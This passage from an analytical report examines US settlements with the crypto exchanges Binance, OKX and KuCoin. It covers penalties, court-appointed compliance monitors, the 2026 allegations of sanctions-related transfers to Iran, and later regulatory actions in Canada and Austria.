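| 2023 | Binance agrees to end anonymous sub-accounts, starts to drop privacy coins and removes Customer A | Settlement talks with FinCEN |

FinCEN concluded that "the most significant changes occurred only after Binance became the subject of investigations", and that Binance made some of them only while negotiating its settlement. The link between investigation and change is clearest in the last row, where Binance gave up customers and products as part of a deal. FinCEN gave no starting dates for the investigations, so its account doesn't show how long Binance resisted change after each one began.

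Universal KYC, the most expensive control, is a less certain case. By August 2021 Binance had been the largest exchange for more than three years, and customers had fewer attractive alternatives. BitMEX lost users and volume when it checked everyone. Binance's share of spot trading grew in 2022, although the failure of its rival FTX that November probably helped. Investigators may have forced the change, but Binance also made it when it could best afford to.

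FinCEN found that trading without KYC let Binance attract customers fast enough to gain the "network effects and economies of scale" of a market leader. American market makers then drove activity, and Binance saved money by delaying spending on compliance. By 2023 it handled about five times the daily volume of its nearest competitor. FinCEN called this an "unfair competitive advantage" over companies that had paid to follow the law.

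FinCEN did not estimate how large Binance would have become without the violations, and some of its lead must have come from low fees, a wide choice of coins and good software. The argument that the violations helped it grow is still convincing. Garland said Zhao had told senior managers that the US market was worth 20% to 30% of potential revenue. Binance also gained more from American firms than the fees they paid, because their liquidity attracted traders in other countries.

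### The plea agreement

On November 21, 2023, Binance pleaded guilty to conspiracy, running an unlicensed money transmitting business and violating sanctions on Iran. It agreed to forfeit $2.51 billion and pay a $1.81 billion fine. It also accepted outside monitors with access to its books and systems, and agreed to review old transactions and file the reports it had skipped.

FinCEN required a "complete exit from the United States". Binance had to review the users FinCEN had identified as having American ties, along with its 35 largest users by revenue, and remove the Americans among them. Its chief compliance officer had to certify the result, and Binance had to repeat the review every year. Starting with the largest accounts made sense because Binance had protected them. The exit applied to the main exchange and left Binance.US open.

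The agencies disagreed about how well Binance had cooperated. OFAC credited it with "substantial cooperation", including an internal investigation and the surrender of incriminating messages. The Department of Justice allowed a 20% reduction from the bottom of the guidelines range, but withheld full credit because Binance had been slow to produce evidence, including recordings of executives discussing US law. FinCEN was the most critical, saying Binance had refused to answer basic questions about the Americans still on its platform. The assessments may have differed because OFAC was mostly asking about past trades, while FinCEN was also asking about customers who still paid fees.

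### Counting the penalties once

Four authorities announced penalties on the same day that added up to about $11.4 billion. But Binance agreed to pay about $4.3 billion, because each authority gave credit for money paid to the others.

| Authority | Announced penalty on Binance | Credited or suspended | Left to pay that authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | $4.316 billion | About $1.8 billion credited toward the other three | About $2.5 billion |
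| FinCEN | $3.4 billion | $2.47 billion credited; $150 million suspended | $780 million |
| OFAC | $968.6 million | $898.6 million covered by the Justice Department payment | $70 million |
| CFTC | $2.7 billion | Remainder overlaps with the other cases | About $950 million, by subtraction |

The CFTC's share in the last row is an inference from the other agencies' numbers. The total is firmer because the CFTC also put it at over $4.3 billion in *Binance and Its CEO, Changpeng Zhao, Agree to Pay $2.85 Billion* (2023). The $2.85 billion in that title includes $150 million from Zhao. FinCEN suspended its $150 million, which Binance would owe only if it broke its promises.

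The U.S. Attorney's Office explained the forfeiture in its *Government's Memorandum Regarding Plea Proceedings* (2023). About $1.61 billion was fees that Binance collected on transactions involving US users. The Justice Department's press release called a matching figure "profit", but the memorandum shows that it was fee income, before costs. The other $898.6 million was the full value of the trades between Americans and Iranians, thousands of times what Binance earned on them.

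The whole payment came to about 2.7 times the fees Binance collected from American customers. By that measure Binance did worse than BitMEX, whose penalties before its 2025 fine were smaller than its American revenue. But the comparison leaves out whatever Binance earned from foreign customers who came for the liquidity that Americans supplied. The settlement did not require Binance to give up those customers or its lead over the exchanges that had obeyed the law.

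### Zhao's plea and sentence

Zhao came to Seattle from the United Arab Emirates to plead guilty to causing Binance to violate the Bank Secrecy Act by failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program. He told the court he wanted to "take responsibility and close this chapter of my life", the Los Angeles Times reported. He resigned as chief executive, and Binance agreed to keep him out of its management until three years after a monitor was appointed. He also promised not to publicly contradict the admitted facts.

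His penalties also overlapped. Prosecutors recommended a $50 million fine and agreed to credit it against the $150 million he owed the CFTC if he paid in time, for a total of $150 million. The former compliance officer, Samuel Lim, agreed to pay the CFTC $1.5 million.

In April 2024 a federal judge in Seattle sentenced Zhao to four months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for three years. The sentence was still harsher than any BitMEX founder had received, since Hayes served his six months at home. The terms prosecutors laid out for the court barred Zhao from running Binance for several years but did not require him to sell his stake, so he remained its owner.

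## Binance since 2024 under two outside monitors

Binance lost its chief executive and $4.3 billion in the 2023 settlement, but it kept its owner, its foreign customers and its lead over other exchanges. The settlement relied on supervision to change how the company behaved. BitMEX had hired consultants only for a few narrow tasks. Binance had to give two monitors access to its records and staff, so it is the better test of whether close oversight produces working controls.

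### Who the monitors are

In 2024, the Justice Department appointed Frances McLeod, a founding partner of the consulting firm Forensic Risk Alliance, as Binance's independent compliance monitor. Her task, as quoted in the firm's *DOJ appoints FRA Founding Partner Frances McLeod as Independent Compliance Monitor*, is to check that Binance keeps the terms of its plea and that its programs against money laundering and sanctions violations are effective. The firm won the job over Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street law firm, according to Kirui's *US DOJ Selects Forensic Risk Alliance to Monitor Binance Compliance* (2024). Fortune (2026) names Sharon Cohen Levin, a partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, as FinCEN's monitor.

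| | Justice Department's monitor | FinCEN's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Frances McLeod, Forensic Risk Alliance | Sharon Cohen Levin, Sullivan & Cromwell |
| Term | Three years, from 2024 | Five years; FinCEN can end it early or add up to one year |
| Main task | Check compliance with the plea agreement and test the AML and sanctions programs | Check compliance with FinCEN's order, oversee two special reviews and test the AML and sanctions programs |
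| Who pays | Binance | Binance |

The two monitors' jobs overlap more than the table shows. FinCEN also told its monitor to check whether Binance keeps its promises to OFAC and the CFTC and follows the relevant parts of the plea agreement. If the Justice Department's monitor left early, FinCEN's would still have authority over many of the same obligations.

### How a monitorship works

FinCEN set out its terms for choosing a monitor in an attachment to the consent order. Binance had 30 days to propose and rank at least three candidates. FinCEN made the choice and could reject them all. If it thought Binance was not proposing people in good faith, it could invite applications from the public. Candidates needed experience in money-laundering and sanctions law and in tracing transfers on a blockchain, the shared ledger that records crypto payments.

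Binance pays the monitor, who might therefore go easy on it in the hope of more work. To guard against this, FinCEN required candidates to certify that they had no ties to Binance in the previous two years. Binance cannot hire the monitor or her firm until two years after her term ends, and cannot discuss doing so before then. Even with these rules, a monitor still has an incentive to be lenient, because a reputation for toughness may keep her off some of the shortlists that companies draw up.

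The monitor is entitled to access any document, facility or employee within the scope of her work, and Binance must use its "best efforts" to give her access to former employees and vendors. Binance may withhold material that is legally privileged or protected by local law. If they can't agree, she can require Binance to explain its refusal to FinCEN in writing, and FinCEN may try to compel access.

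FinCEN asked its monitor to take a "risk-based approach" and said it did not expect her to fully review every business line or market. She may rely on Binance's own audits and sampling if she trusts their quality. This reliance is probably unavoidable at an exchange this large, but it means her conclusions partly depend on the honesty of the people she is checking.

Binance can also object to her recommendations as too expensive, impractical or contrary to local law, and propose alternatives. If she and Binance still disagree, FinCEN considers the dispute, and Binance doesn't have to act on the recommendation in the meantime.

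The monitor conducts at least five reviews. She sets the scope in the first, examines Binance's plan for fixing its program in the second, and checks whether the fixes work in the next two. In the last, she decides whether she can certify that the program is reasonably designed and implemented to prevent and detect violations.

If she finds possible misconduct, she normally tells Binance's general counsel and chief compliance officer. But if senior managers may be involved, or someone may have obstructed justice, the order encourages her to report directly to FinCEN without telling the company. Given what Binance's managers had done before 2023, this may be her most important power.

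### What FinCEN's monitor has to check

Each year by January 1, Binance must report on its 35 largest users by revenue and anyone FinCEN has identified as having US ties, then remove or restrict any Americans within 30 days. In the first check, the monitor and FinCEN could order it to remove more customers than it had proposed. The yearly check has an obvious gap, because Binance has to examine customers outside the top 35 only if FinCEN has already identified their US ties.

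A second task concerns the suspicious activity reports that Binance never filed. An outside consultant, whom the monitor proposes and Binance pays, reviews transactions from January 2018 to December 2022. If the consultant, the monitor or FinCEN thinks a transaction needed a report, Binance must file one. FinCEN's findings cover July 2017 to July 2023, so the review leaves out about a year of the conduct at issue.

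The consultant's findings were due by May 2025. Binance then had 90 days to file the missing reports and could take 60 more without asking. If FinCEN gave no further extension, Binance should have finished by the end of October 2025, and the monitor should have delivered her report on the results by about June 2026.

For new transactions, however, FinCEN excluded ongoing reporting duties from the monitor's evaluation, probably because Binance was supposed to have left the United States. She still examines whether Binance can spot suspicious activity and report it in the countries where it must. But American investigators could not count on receiving a report if dirty money moved through the exchange in 2025.

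The third task is a review of the whole AML program by another consultant. FinCEN asked for particular attention to the weaknesses in its findings. The consultant has to examine:

- whether Binance has verified everyone who can move money through a sub-account;
- whether the chief executive's office, the VIP team or other business staff can overrule compliance decisions;
- whether the company protects employees who report violations internally;
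- whether customers it dropped because of Russian risk can get back in.

The second and third items on that list would become important in 2026.

FinCEN suspended a $150 million penalty that it can collect if Binance breaks its undertakings. FinCEN decides "in its sole discretion" whether that has happened, and Binance would then have ten days to pay. Binance also gave up the right to contest the penalty in court. The penalty alone is a weak threat, since it is less than a tenth of the $1.61 billion in fees that Binance collected on transactions involving Americans. But a breach would expose Binance to much more, because FinCEN could also reopen the settled case, seek the maximum penalties and use Binance's own statements as evidence.

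The same discretion lets FinCEN do nothing. No outsider can require it to collect the money or explain why it hasn't. The strength of the threat therefore depends on who runs the agency and how much they care about the case.

### What outsiders cannot see

Only FinCEN, OFAC, the CFTC and the Justice Department are meant to receive the monitor's reports, though FinCEN can publish them if it thinks that would help its work. FinCEN's main reasons for secrecy are that the reports contain confidential business information and that publishing them could discourage cooperation or interfere with investigations. Both are reasonable. An employee is more likely to talk to a monitor who won't publish the conversation, and a money launderer could learn a lot from a list of gaps in Binance's controls.

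Because the monitors' reports aren't public, outsiders can't tell a successful monitorship from a failing one. The reports would show whether the yearly checks found any Americans, how many old transactions Binance had to report, which recommendations it resisted and whether the monitor found misconduct. In April 2026, with allegations about Binance in several newspapers, Fortune noted that both monitors had "remained quiet". The rules require that silence, so it isn't evidence of whether the monitorships are working.

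Some information still gets out through Binance's public statements, former employees who talk to reporters, and prosecutors' court filings. These sources are biased in opposite directions, since companies advertise success and dismissed employees tend to describe failure.

### What counts in Binance's favor

Binance's compliance had begun to improve before any monitor arrived. FinCEN wrote in 2023 that Binance had "substantially enhanced" its sanctions and AML program and would no longer let customers linked to terrorist financing stay on the platform or withdraw their money. It added that Binance had recently shown "an improved commitment to AML compliance". This praise carries some weight because FinCEN was the harshest of the agencies, although it gave the praise while Binance was negotiating a settlement.

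The 2026 allegations began with Binance's own investigators, who had the skill and data to trace money to Iranian wallets. This counts in Binance's favor, because a company that wanted compliance only on paper would have had little use for investigators this capable.

Criminal money also turns up at exchanges that registered from the start. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, found that a Binance address belonging to an alleged Sinaloa cartel launderer had received nearly all its funds, more than $700,000, from accounts at Coinbase. A suspicious transfer therefore proves little about a firm's controls, and the firm's response when its staff find one is more informative.

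### The investigators who traced money to Iran

In February 2026, Schwartz and Weiss reported in *Binance fires top investigators who claim to have uncovered evidence* that Binance had dismissed investigators who believed they had found violations of sanctions on Iran, amid a wider shake-up of its compliance staff. Ten days later the New York Times put the transfers in question at $1.7 billion, while other accounts range from $1 billion to nearly $2 billion. EconoTimes' *Binance Investigators Link $1.7 Billion in Transfers to Iranian Wallets* (2026) reported that about $1.2 billion of the $1.7 billion went through four accounts associated with a company called Blessed Trust over two years.

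The Block's *Binance denies firing investigators over reported $1.7 billion crypto flows to Iran* summarizes reporting by the Times and the Wall Street Journal. According to documents both newspapers cited, the investigators concluded that the money ultimately supported Iran-backed groups such as the Houthis in Yemen. The Times reported that Binance disciplined at least four of them shortly after they raised the transfers. The Journal reported that executives dismantled the inquiry weeks after President Trump pardoned Zhao.

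Binance denied that it had broken sanctions law or punished anyone for raising compliance concerns, RTTNews reported. It said it had disciplined the investigators for mishandling confidential client data. It also said that its relationship with Blessed Trust ended in January 2026.

Binance's denial of a sanctions violation could be true even if every reported transfer took place. The 2023 case rested on trades that Binance's software had matched between Americans and Iranians. The law is less clear when a customer outside the United States sends crypto to an Iranian wallet, and the legality may depend on whether an American person or company was involved. But Binance had also promised the Justice Department and OFAC that it would run an effective sanctions program, and large unexplained flows to Iran would be relevant to whether it kept that promise, whether or not each transfer was illegal.

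The reason for the firings is harder to settle. Investigators building a case may copy client records they are not supposed to, so the company's account is plausible. But a company that wanted to get rid of them could also use a data rule as a pretext. It would help to know whether Binance disciplined other employees as severely for similar breaches, and whether it assigned anyone else to finish the inquiry.

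The timing looks bad for Binance, which by these accounts suspended or fired the investigators in 2025 but did not end its relationship with Blessed Trust until January 2026. At least part of the two-year period must also have come after the November 2023 plea. It is less clear that the pardon led executives to shut down the inquiry, because they might have done so that autumn anyway.

Both monitors had reason to look into the firings, and FinCEN's monitor had explicit instructions to consider how Binance treats employees who report violations. The Block also reported that several senior compliance officials had left and that Binance was looking for a successor to Noah Perlman, its chief compliance officer. The chief compliance officer signs the yearly certificate on American customers.

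### An executive flagged by investigators

On December 1, 2026, the New York Times reported a second case, that of José David Roa Santana, an executive who helped run part of Binance's Latin American payments business. In October and November 2024, Roa received $65,700 from a wallet that a blockchain analysis firm linked to a cocaine-smuggling operation, according to CoinLab (2026), a crypto news site summarizing the Times report. International Business Times' *Binance Delayed Firing Executive Flagged in Federal Drug Trafficking Investigations* (2026) adds that, according to company records, Roa had exchanged hundreds of thousands of dollars with users whose transactions were linked to suspected trafficking.

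Binance's delay matters more for judging the company than the transfers do. It restricted the account and opened an internal investigation in June 2026, more than a year after subpoenas from the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Department of Homeland Security had drawn attention to the account. It fired Roa on August 19 and passed its findings to the Justice Department. According to the Times, Binance delayed partly out of concern for its business in the region.

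According to CoinLab, Eleanor Hughes, Binance's chief legal officer, conceded that the company should have fired Roa sooner and promised a review of how such cases reach senior managers. The internal investigation did not establish why Roa made the transfers, and the Times found no evidence of criminal charges against him.

One executive's conduct doesn't show how a whole company behaves, and Binance did eventually report him to prosecutors, which is better than the "strong hint" it used to give VIPs under investigation. But the payments and the delay both came after the Justice Department had appointed its monitor. The delay reportedly happened because business interests overruled compliance, which is the problem FinCEN had told its consultant to look for.

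### Washington changes its mind about monitors

While Binance was adjusting to its monitors, the Justice Department was becoming more reluctant to appoint monitors at all. In May 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of its Criminal Division, told prosecutors to impose a monitor only when the expected benefit outweighed the cost and the burden on the business. He told them to consider the risk that the crime would recur, whether another regulator was already overseeing the company, and how well its compliance program worked. If they did appoint a monitor, they had to cap its fees and approve a budget.

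The department also reviewed its existing monitorships. In March 2025 it had ended Glencore's monitorships well before their terms were up. Glencore, a mining and commodity-trading company, had pleaded guilty to bribery and market manipulation in 2022. The department also ended the monitorship of the British bank NatWest early.

There are sensible arguments for the change. Monitors are expensive, companies complain that monitors expand their own assignments, and a firm that has fixed its problem gains little from a third year of inspections. The argument against early release is that prosecutors have to judge whether the problem is fixed while the company has every reason to look its best.

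In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Binance and the Justice Department were discussing an early end to Binance's three-year monitorship, though the department had not made a decision, according to Blockworks' *Binance in talks with DOJ to end compliance monitor*. Binance had a respectable argument under the Galeotti criteria, since FinCEN's monitor was already covering much of the same ground. Its argument was weakest on the risk of recurrence, which was the subject of the investigators' allegations that had not yet become public.

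Trump pardoned Zhao the following month and later called the prosecution politically motivated, RTTNews reported. His claim makes more sense as a complaint about prosecutors' priorities than as an argument that Zhao had done nothing wrong, because Zhao pleaded guilty and the evidence against him included his own messages.

The pardon did less for Binance than the BitMEX pardons had done for BitMEX, because Trump pardoned Zhao and not the company. Binance's conviction, its monitors and its undertakings to FinCEN all remained. Zhao's exclusion from management, which Binance had accepted in its plea agreement, apparently remained too. Zhao could return in 2027, and an early release would not bring that date forward, because under the terms that the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) gave the court, the end of the ban depends on when the monitor was appointed.

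### Letters from Congress and new inquiries

The Iran reports brought political pressure in the other direction. On February 24, 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal, the top Democrat on the Senate's investigations subcommittee, asked Binance for records about the transfers and the dismissals (Bloomberg Government, *Senator Opens Binance Probe Into Alleged Iran, Russia Violations*, 2026). His inquiry also covered claims that Binance had helped people evade sanctions on Russian oil.

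On April 17, Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, about the Justice Department's monitor. In a parallel letter to FinCEN's director, published by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), he asked whether anyone had changed the scope of the monitorship, whether Binance had obstructed it, whether the monitor had reported misconduct and whether FinCEN had discussed ending the monitorship early. He also asked for the monitor's reports. As a member of the minority party, he could not compel an answer by himself. Even a senior senator had to ask these basic questions, which suggests that little of a monitorship is visible from outside.

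Two House Democrats, Casten and Meeks (2026), went further in May by addressing their letter to both monitors as well as to the Justice and Treasury departments. A group of Senate Democrats led by Adam Schiff also cited reports of ties between Binance and members of the Trump administration, according to Law360's *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance*. Opponents of the administration have a political motive to press the issue, but their questions about the monitors would be reasonable coming from either party.

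In September 2026 the Justice Department also said that companies had used Binance to send $1.5 billion in crypto to Iran (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ says companies used Binance to funnel $1.5 billion in crypto*). That is close to the amount the investigators had found, though the two totals may not cover the same transfers. The same month, federal prosecutors in Manhattan asked to seize $61 million from Binance that they said came from black-market sales of Iranian oil.

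According to FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a Bloomberg report, those prosecutors were examining whether Binance had broken sanctions by failing to stop certain transactions. The department was also reviewing whether Binance had kept to the 2023 settlement. On October 9 Tysen Duva, the head of the Criminal Division, confirmed the investigation was continuing but gave no details and did not say that Binance had breached the agreement. Binance said it was still strengthening its controls and would cooperate with law enforcement. Prosecutors had not accused the company or its employees of wrongdoing, and the investigation could end without charges.

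Daodu (2026), in *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again*, described the exchange in late September as still under its monitor, so the talks about an early release had evidently not succeeded by then. News coverage up to December 2, 2026 reported no new charges against Binance.

At the end of October, North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. The U.S. Department of Justice, which was supervising and investigating Binance, was now also recovering its stolen money. By late November the government had helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion, according to the department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). In the same announcement, Duva, who had confirmed the investigation six weeks earlier, praised cooperation with the crypto industry.

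It is right to help a theft victim that is under investigation for something else, and the hack is not evidence that Binance broke its settlement. The monitors' assignments cover money laundering and sanctions and have little to do with whether an exchange can keep its coins safe, so a company can keep every promise it made to prosecutors and still be a dangerous place for customers to leave their money.

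### Judging the monitorship by the four outcomes

Binance now does more than comply on paper. Since the settlement, its staff have traced money to Iran, and the company has sent prosecutors evidence about one of its own executives. But if the Journal's account of the dismantled inquiry is right, managers could still stop compliance work when they disliked what it found.

Binance's exit from the US market seems to have held so far. The 2026 allegations concern Iran, Russian oil and drug money, not Americans trading on the main exchange. This is weak evidence, because the previous exit also looked genuine from outside, and FinCEN needed internal records to show otherwise. FinCEN now receives a yearly list of the largest customers' US ties, which makes another case like Customer A riskier for Binance.

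The evidence on whether Binance's controls work is mixed. Binance detected the Iranian transfers and received warnings about Roa, but on the reported facts it acted late both times, when revenue was at stake and acting meant confronting a business partner or a regional executive. This judgment is provisional, because Binance's explanation for the firings could still turn out to be true and outsiders see few of the cases it handles properly.

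Nobody can yet tell whether Binance's compliance will last, because the monitors are still there and prosecutors are still investigating. The Justice Department's monitorship should end in 2027, around when Zhao's exclusion from management expires. FinCEN's should run until about 2029, unless it ends early.

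## OKX and KuCoin, two plea bargains with different terms

OKX and KuCoin, both Seychelles companies, pleaded guilty in early 2025 to operating an unlicensed money transmitting business. The US Attorney's Office in Manhattan negotiated both deals and announced them four weeks apart. Neither deal required a monitor. KuCoin agreed to leave the United States and part with its founders. OKX kept its founder, agreed to keep a consultant, and relaunched an American exchange within two months. By the end of 2026, OKX was in business with the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, and KuCoin was contesting decisions by regulators in Canada and Austria.

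### How they served Americans

OKX's conduct resembled Binance's. From 2017 it had an official policy against US customers, and it blocked US internet addresses while knowing that a cheap VPN would defeat the block. According to *OKX Pleads Guilty To Violating U.S. Anti-Money Laundering Laws*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, new customers could trade without KYC checks until about November 2022, and existing ones until at least early 2023. Until early 2024, customers could also trade through brokers that gave OKX no information about them.

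Even after OKX introduced the checks, customers could easily cheat them. In April 2023 an employee told a potential American customer, "you could just put a random country and it should go through", and suggested entering the United Arab Emirates and random digits for the ID number. OKX did not verify the answers then. In January 2024 the same employee asked another American about a "workaround".

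American customers traded more than $1 trillion on OKX between 2018 and early 2024. One firm traded more than $1 trillion by itself, so it may have made up most of the total. As at Binance, the biggest American clients supplied liquidity that helped attract other customers.

KuCoin had more American customers than OKX but earned less from them. About 1.5 million registered U.S. users paid it at least $184.5 million in fees between September 2017 and March 2024, or roughly $123 each, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Kucoin Pleads Guilty To Unlicensed Money Transmission Charge*). KuCoin did not ask customers for identification until at least July 2023. That August it began requiring identification from new customers and from existing customers who wanted to keep trading, but not from those who only wanted to close positions or withdraw funds. The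 exemption for withdrawals was a serious gap because money launderers need that step most.

OKX had less excuse than KuCoin for failing to register with FinCEN. Its American affiliate, OKCoin USA, was already registered, so the group knew how to do it.

### What each company gave up

| | KuCoin | OKX |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty plea | January 27, 2025 | February 24, 2025 |
| Suspicious or criminal transactions | Billions of dollars | More than $5 billion |
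| Forfeiture | $184.5 million | $420.3 million |
| Criminal fine | $112.9 million | $84.4 million |
| Total | $297.4 million | $504.7 million |
| US market | Leave for at least two years | Keep US customers off the main exchange |
| Outside adviser | None announced | Compliance consultant until February 2027 |
| Founders | Two leave management; prosecutors defer charges | No charges against any employee |

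KuCoin forfeited the amount that prosecutors said it had earned in fees from Americans, so its only further loss was the fine, about 61 cents per dollar of those fees. Binance's total payment was 2.7 times its American fees, partly because of its sanctions violations. Prosecutors described OKX's American earnings only as hundreds of millions of dollars in fees and profits, which is too vague for the same comparison.

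OKX paid the smaller fine even though far more money passed through it. Prosecutors took 25% off the bottom of the recommended range because OKX had cooperated and fixed its failings in good time. Without the discount, it would have paid about $112.5 million, almost exactly what KuCoin paid. "In good time" was generous, since the Justice Department was already investigating OKX in 2023 and the company didn't close the broker loophole until about early 2024.

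### What a consultant can and cannot do

OKX told its customers, apparently as good news, that the settlement involved "no government appointed monitor" (quoted in Weiss (2025), *Crypto exchange OKX relaunches in U.S. two months after settling with DOJ*). However, it had to keep paying a compliance consultant. The two jobs are easy to confuse because in both an outsider works inside the company at the company's expense.

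| | OKX's consultant | Binance's monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | OKX, about a year before its plea | The Justice Department and FinCEN |
| Subject | Keeping Americans off the main exchange | AML and sanctions programs and the settlement terms |
| Reports to | OKX, under the announced terms | The government |
| If managers are involved in misconduct | No announced procedure | FinCEN's monitor can go to FinCEN without telling the company |

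A good consultant can still do a lot. It can design checks on documents, internet addresses and company ownership, the three places where Binance's ban on Americans failed. It can start work before a case ends, as OKX's did, whereas Binance's monitors arrived only after its plea. Its advice also leaves a record, and OKX promised to keep cooperating with prosecutors, who could ask what the consultant recommended and whether managers followed it.

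But the announced terms give the consultant no power to overrule managers or demand documents, and no duty to warn prosecutors. The consultant's assignment is also limited to keeping Americans out, so OKX could satisfy it even if a European drug gang laundered money through the main exchange, although laundering was a large part of what prosecutors complained about.

A consultant's duties depend on the terms of the appointment. The consultants at BitMEX and Binance had a broader job, because they had to search old transactions for unreported suspicious activity.

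### Exit as a settlement term

KuCoin's exit is simpler than either arrangement. It removes the American customers who gave US authorities their reason to supervise the company, and it costs the government very little. It also costs KuCoin less than it sounds. The company's American fees averaged about $28 million a year, so two years away would cost it roughly $57 million, half the fine. This estimate is crude because trading fees rise and fall with crypto prices, and it leaves out later fees from customers who would have stayed for good.

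Prosecutors announced no monitor, consultant or yearly customer review like Binance's to confirm that KuCoin had left the US market. KuCoin's founders have a personal reason to want the deal to hold, because the government will drop the charges against them after two years if they meet the conditions of their deferred prosecution agreements. But they no longer run the exchange that has to keep Americans out.

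In its statement on the settlement, KuCoin (2025) said it was exploring ways to return to the United States "with the necessary licenses". The minimum period of its exit ends in late January 2027, and OKX's consultant can leave the following month. After that, none of the main announced terms will restrict either company in the United States.

### OKX's return

The exchange OKX relaunched for Americans in April 2025 was legally separate from the one that had pleaded guilty. It was the registered affiliate formerly called OKCoin, with new software and a regional headquarters in San Jose. Roshan Robert, who had spent many years at Barclays, became its chief executive. He told Weiss the plans predated President Trump's second term, and his hiring in September 2024 supports that. He also welcomed the new administration's less aggressive approach.

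Lawmakers had intended something like this, with Americans trading on a registered exchange and the offshore one refusing them. But Binance had the same structure from 2019 and still kept big American clients on its main exchange. The structure works only if Americans, especially large trading firms, stay off the offshore platform. OKX's consultant is supposed to help with that, but the public has seen no results.

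Established finance has accepted OKX quickly. In March 2026 Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, announced an investment that valued OKX at $25 billion (Grigera Naón, *NYSE owner and crypto exchange OKX seek SEC clearance*, 2026). The whole criminal penalty was about 2% of that valuation. In October a joint venture called OKXICE filed with the SEC to sell tokenized stocks, which are blockchain tokens backed by real shares. *NYSE Parent's Tokenized Stock Venture Set To Open With 113 Assets* (International Business Times, 2026) reported in late November that the venture was about to open.

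The venture's co-chair is Andrew Cuomo, a former New York governor who began advising OKX in 2023 while it was under investigation. Law360's *OKX's Legal Bench Gets Overhaul From Former NY Regulator* describes a longtime Cuomo associate rebuilding the legal department into a "competitive advantage". ICE's investment is no substitute for an independent test of OKX's controls. ICE had good reason to examine OKX's compliance before putting its money and name behind the company, but it was also buying a share of the profits.

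In November 2026 FinCEN alleged $16.7 billion in illicit activity at MEXC, an exchange that competes with OKX. OKX's founder, Star Xu, then warned customers that OKX might freeze transfers coming directly from MEXC, according to Basis Desk's *OKX Warns Users on Direct MEXC Transfers After FinCEN Order* (2026). The warning could reduce OKX's deposits, but it also discouraged people from using a competitor, so it is weak evidence of how OKX would treat a valuable customer of its own.

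### KuCoin in Canada and the European Union

KuCoin's settlement statement described "significant strides in compliance" over the previous two years and licenses in several countries. But in July 2025 Canada's financial intelligence agency, FINTRAC, fined KuCoin C$19.55 million for failing to register and to report large and suspicious crypto transactions, announcing the penalty that September (FINTRAC, 2025). Zawya reported that the fine was the agency's largest at the time. It was about US$14 million, or a twentieth of what KuCoin had paid in the United States.

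The missing reports included 2,952 transactions of C$10,000 or more between June 2021 and May 8, 2024, according to Morton's *FinTRAC fines KuCoin for failing to report suspicious crypto transactions*. These failures came before the guilty plea, so they aren't evidence that KuCoin resumed its violations afterward. But the period runs about nine months past the start of mandatory KYC and about six weeks past the American indictment. KuCoin had begun to identify its customers but was still not sending Canada the reports that identification is meant to make possible.

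KuCoin called the fine "excessive and punitive" and appealed to the Federal Court. FINTRAC's *Public notice of administrative monetary penalties* shows that Binance also appealed its 2024 penalty of C$6 million, while Canada's largest banks paid theirs. A casino, a lottery company and several estate agents appealed too, so an appeal alone is weak evidence of how a company regards regulation.

KuCoin faced restrictions in the European Union before it could do much business there. On November 27, 2025, Austria's Financial Market Authority (FMA) licensed its Vienna subsidiary under the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, which lets an exchange licensed in one member state serve customers across the bloc. The subsidiary then lost its anti-money-laundering officer and its sanctions officer, along with their deputies. In February 2026 the FMA banned it from taking new business and, separately,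 from starting operations. The FMA lifted the first ban in May, after KuCoin filled those posts, but kept the second because KuCoin had not yet filled other senior posts or met all governance requirements.

On November 27, 2026, a year to the day after granting the license, the FMA ordered the subsidiary to stop all business. KuCoin appealed on December 3. According to Basis Desk's *KuCoin EU Appeals Austrian FMA Business Prohibition* (2026), KuCoin argued that Austrian law allows such summary orders only when danger is imminent, and that the subsidiary had taken on no clients and offered no trading since February 4. The argument has some force, since a company with no active trading seems unlikely to pose an urgent danger. But KuCoin also acknowledged that the order concerned organizational measures it had still not carried out. It said it would obey the order during the appeal.

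FinCEN registers a firm before finding out whether its compliance program works, whereas Austria's FMA checked that named people held specific jobs and stopped the business when those jobs fell vacant. If KuCoin's account is right, no customer traded while the jobs were vacant, which would be a better result than any of the American cases produced at that stage. But the license had little effect on KuCoin's main exchange, which kept operating from outside the EU.

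KuCoin may soon face a wider ban. In December 2026 the European Commission included it in a draft of the EU's 22nd sanctions package against Russia, according to UNN's *ЄС пропонує заборону криптобіржі KuCoin у новому пакеті санкцій проти рф* (2026), relaying a Reuters report. KuCoin has stopped serving users in Russia and Belarus, and said the Austrian order did not accuse it of breaking EU sanctions.

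### Whether removing the founders mattered

KuCoin's founders, Chun Gan and Ke Tang, each forfeited about $2.7 million and gave up any role in running the exchange. BitMEX's founders had agreed to pay $10 million each. Xu faced no charges and still speaks for OKX.

Judged by public events, OKX, which kept its founder, Xu, has done better than KuCoin, which lost Gan and Tang. It is hard to credit Xu for that, or to blame KuCoin's troubles on its founders' departure. OKX already had a registered American company to build on and could afford well-connected advisers. KuCoin's Canadian violations date from before its founders left. The Austrian ones came afterward, under BC Wong, the former chief legal officer whom KuCoin promoted to chief executive. Because KuCoin replaced its founders with an insider, its case is a weak test of whether new leadership changes a company.

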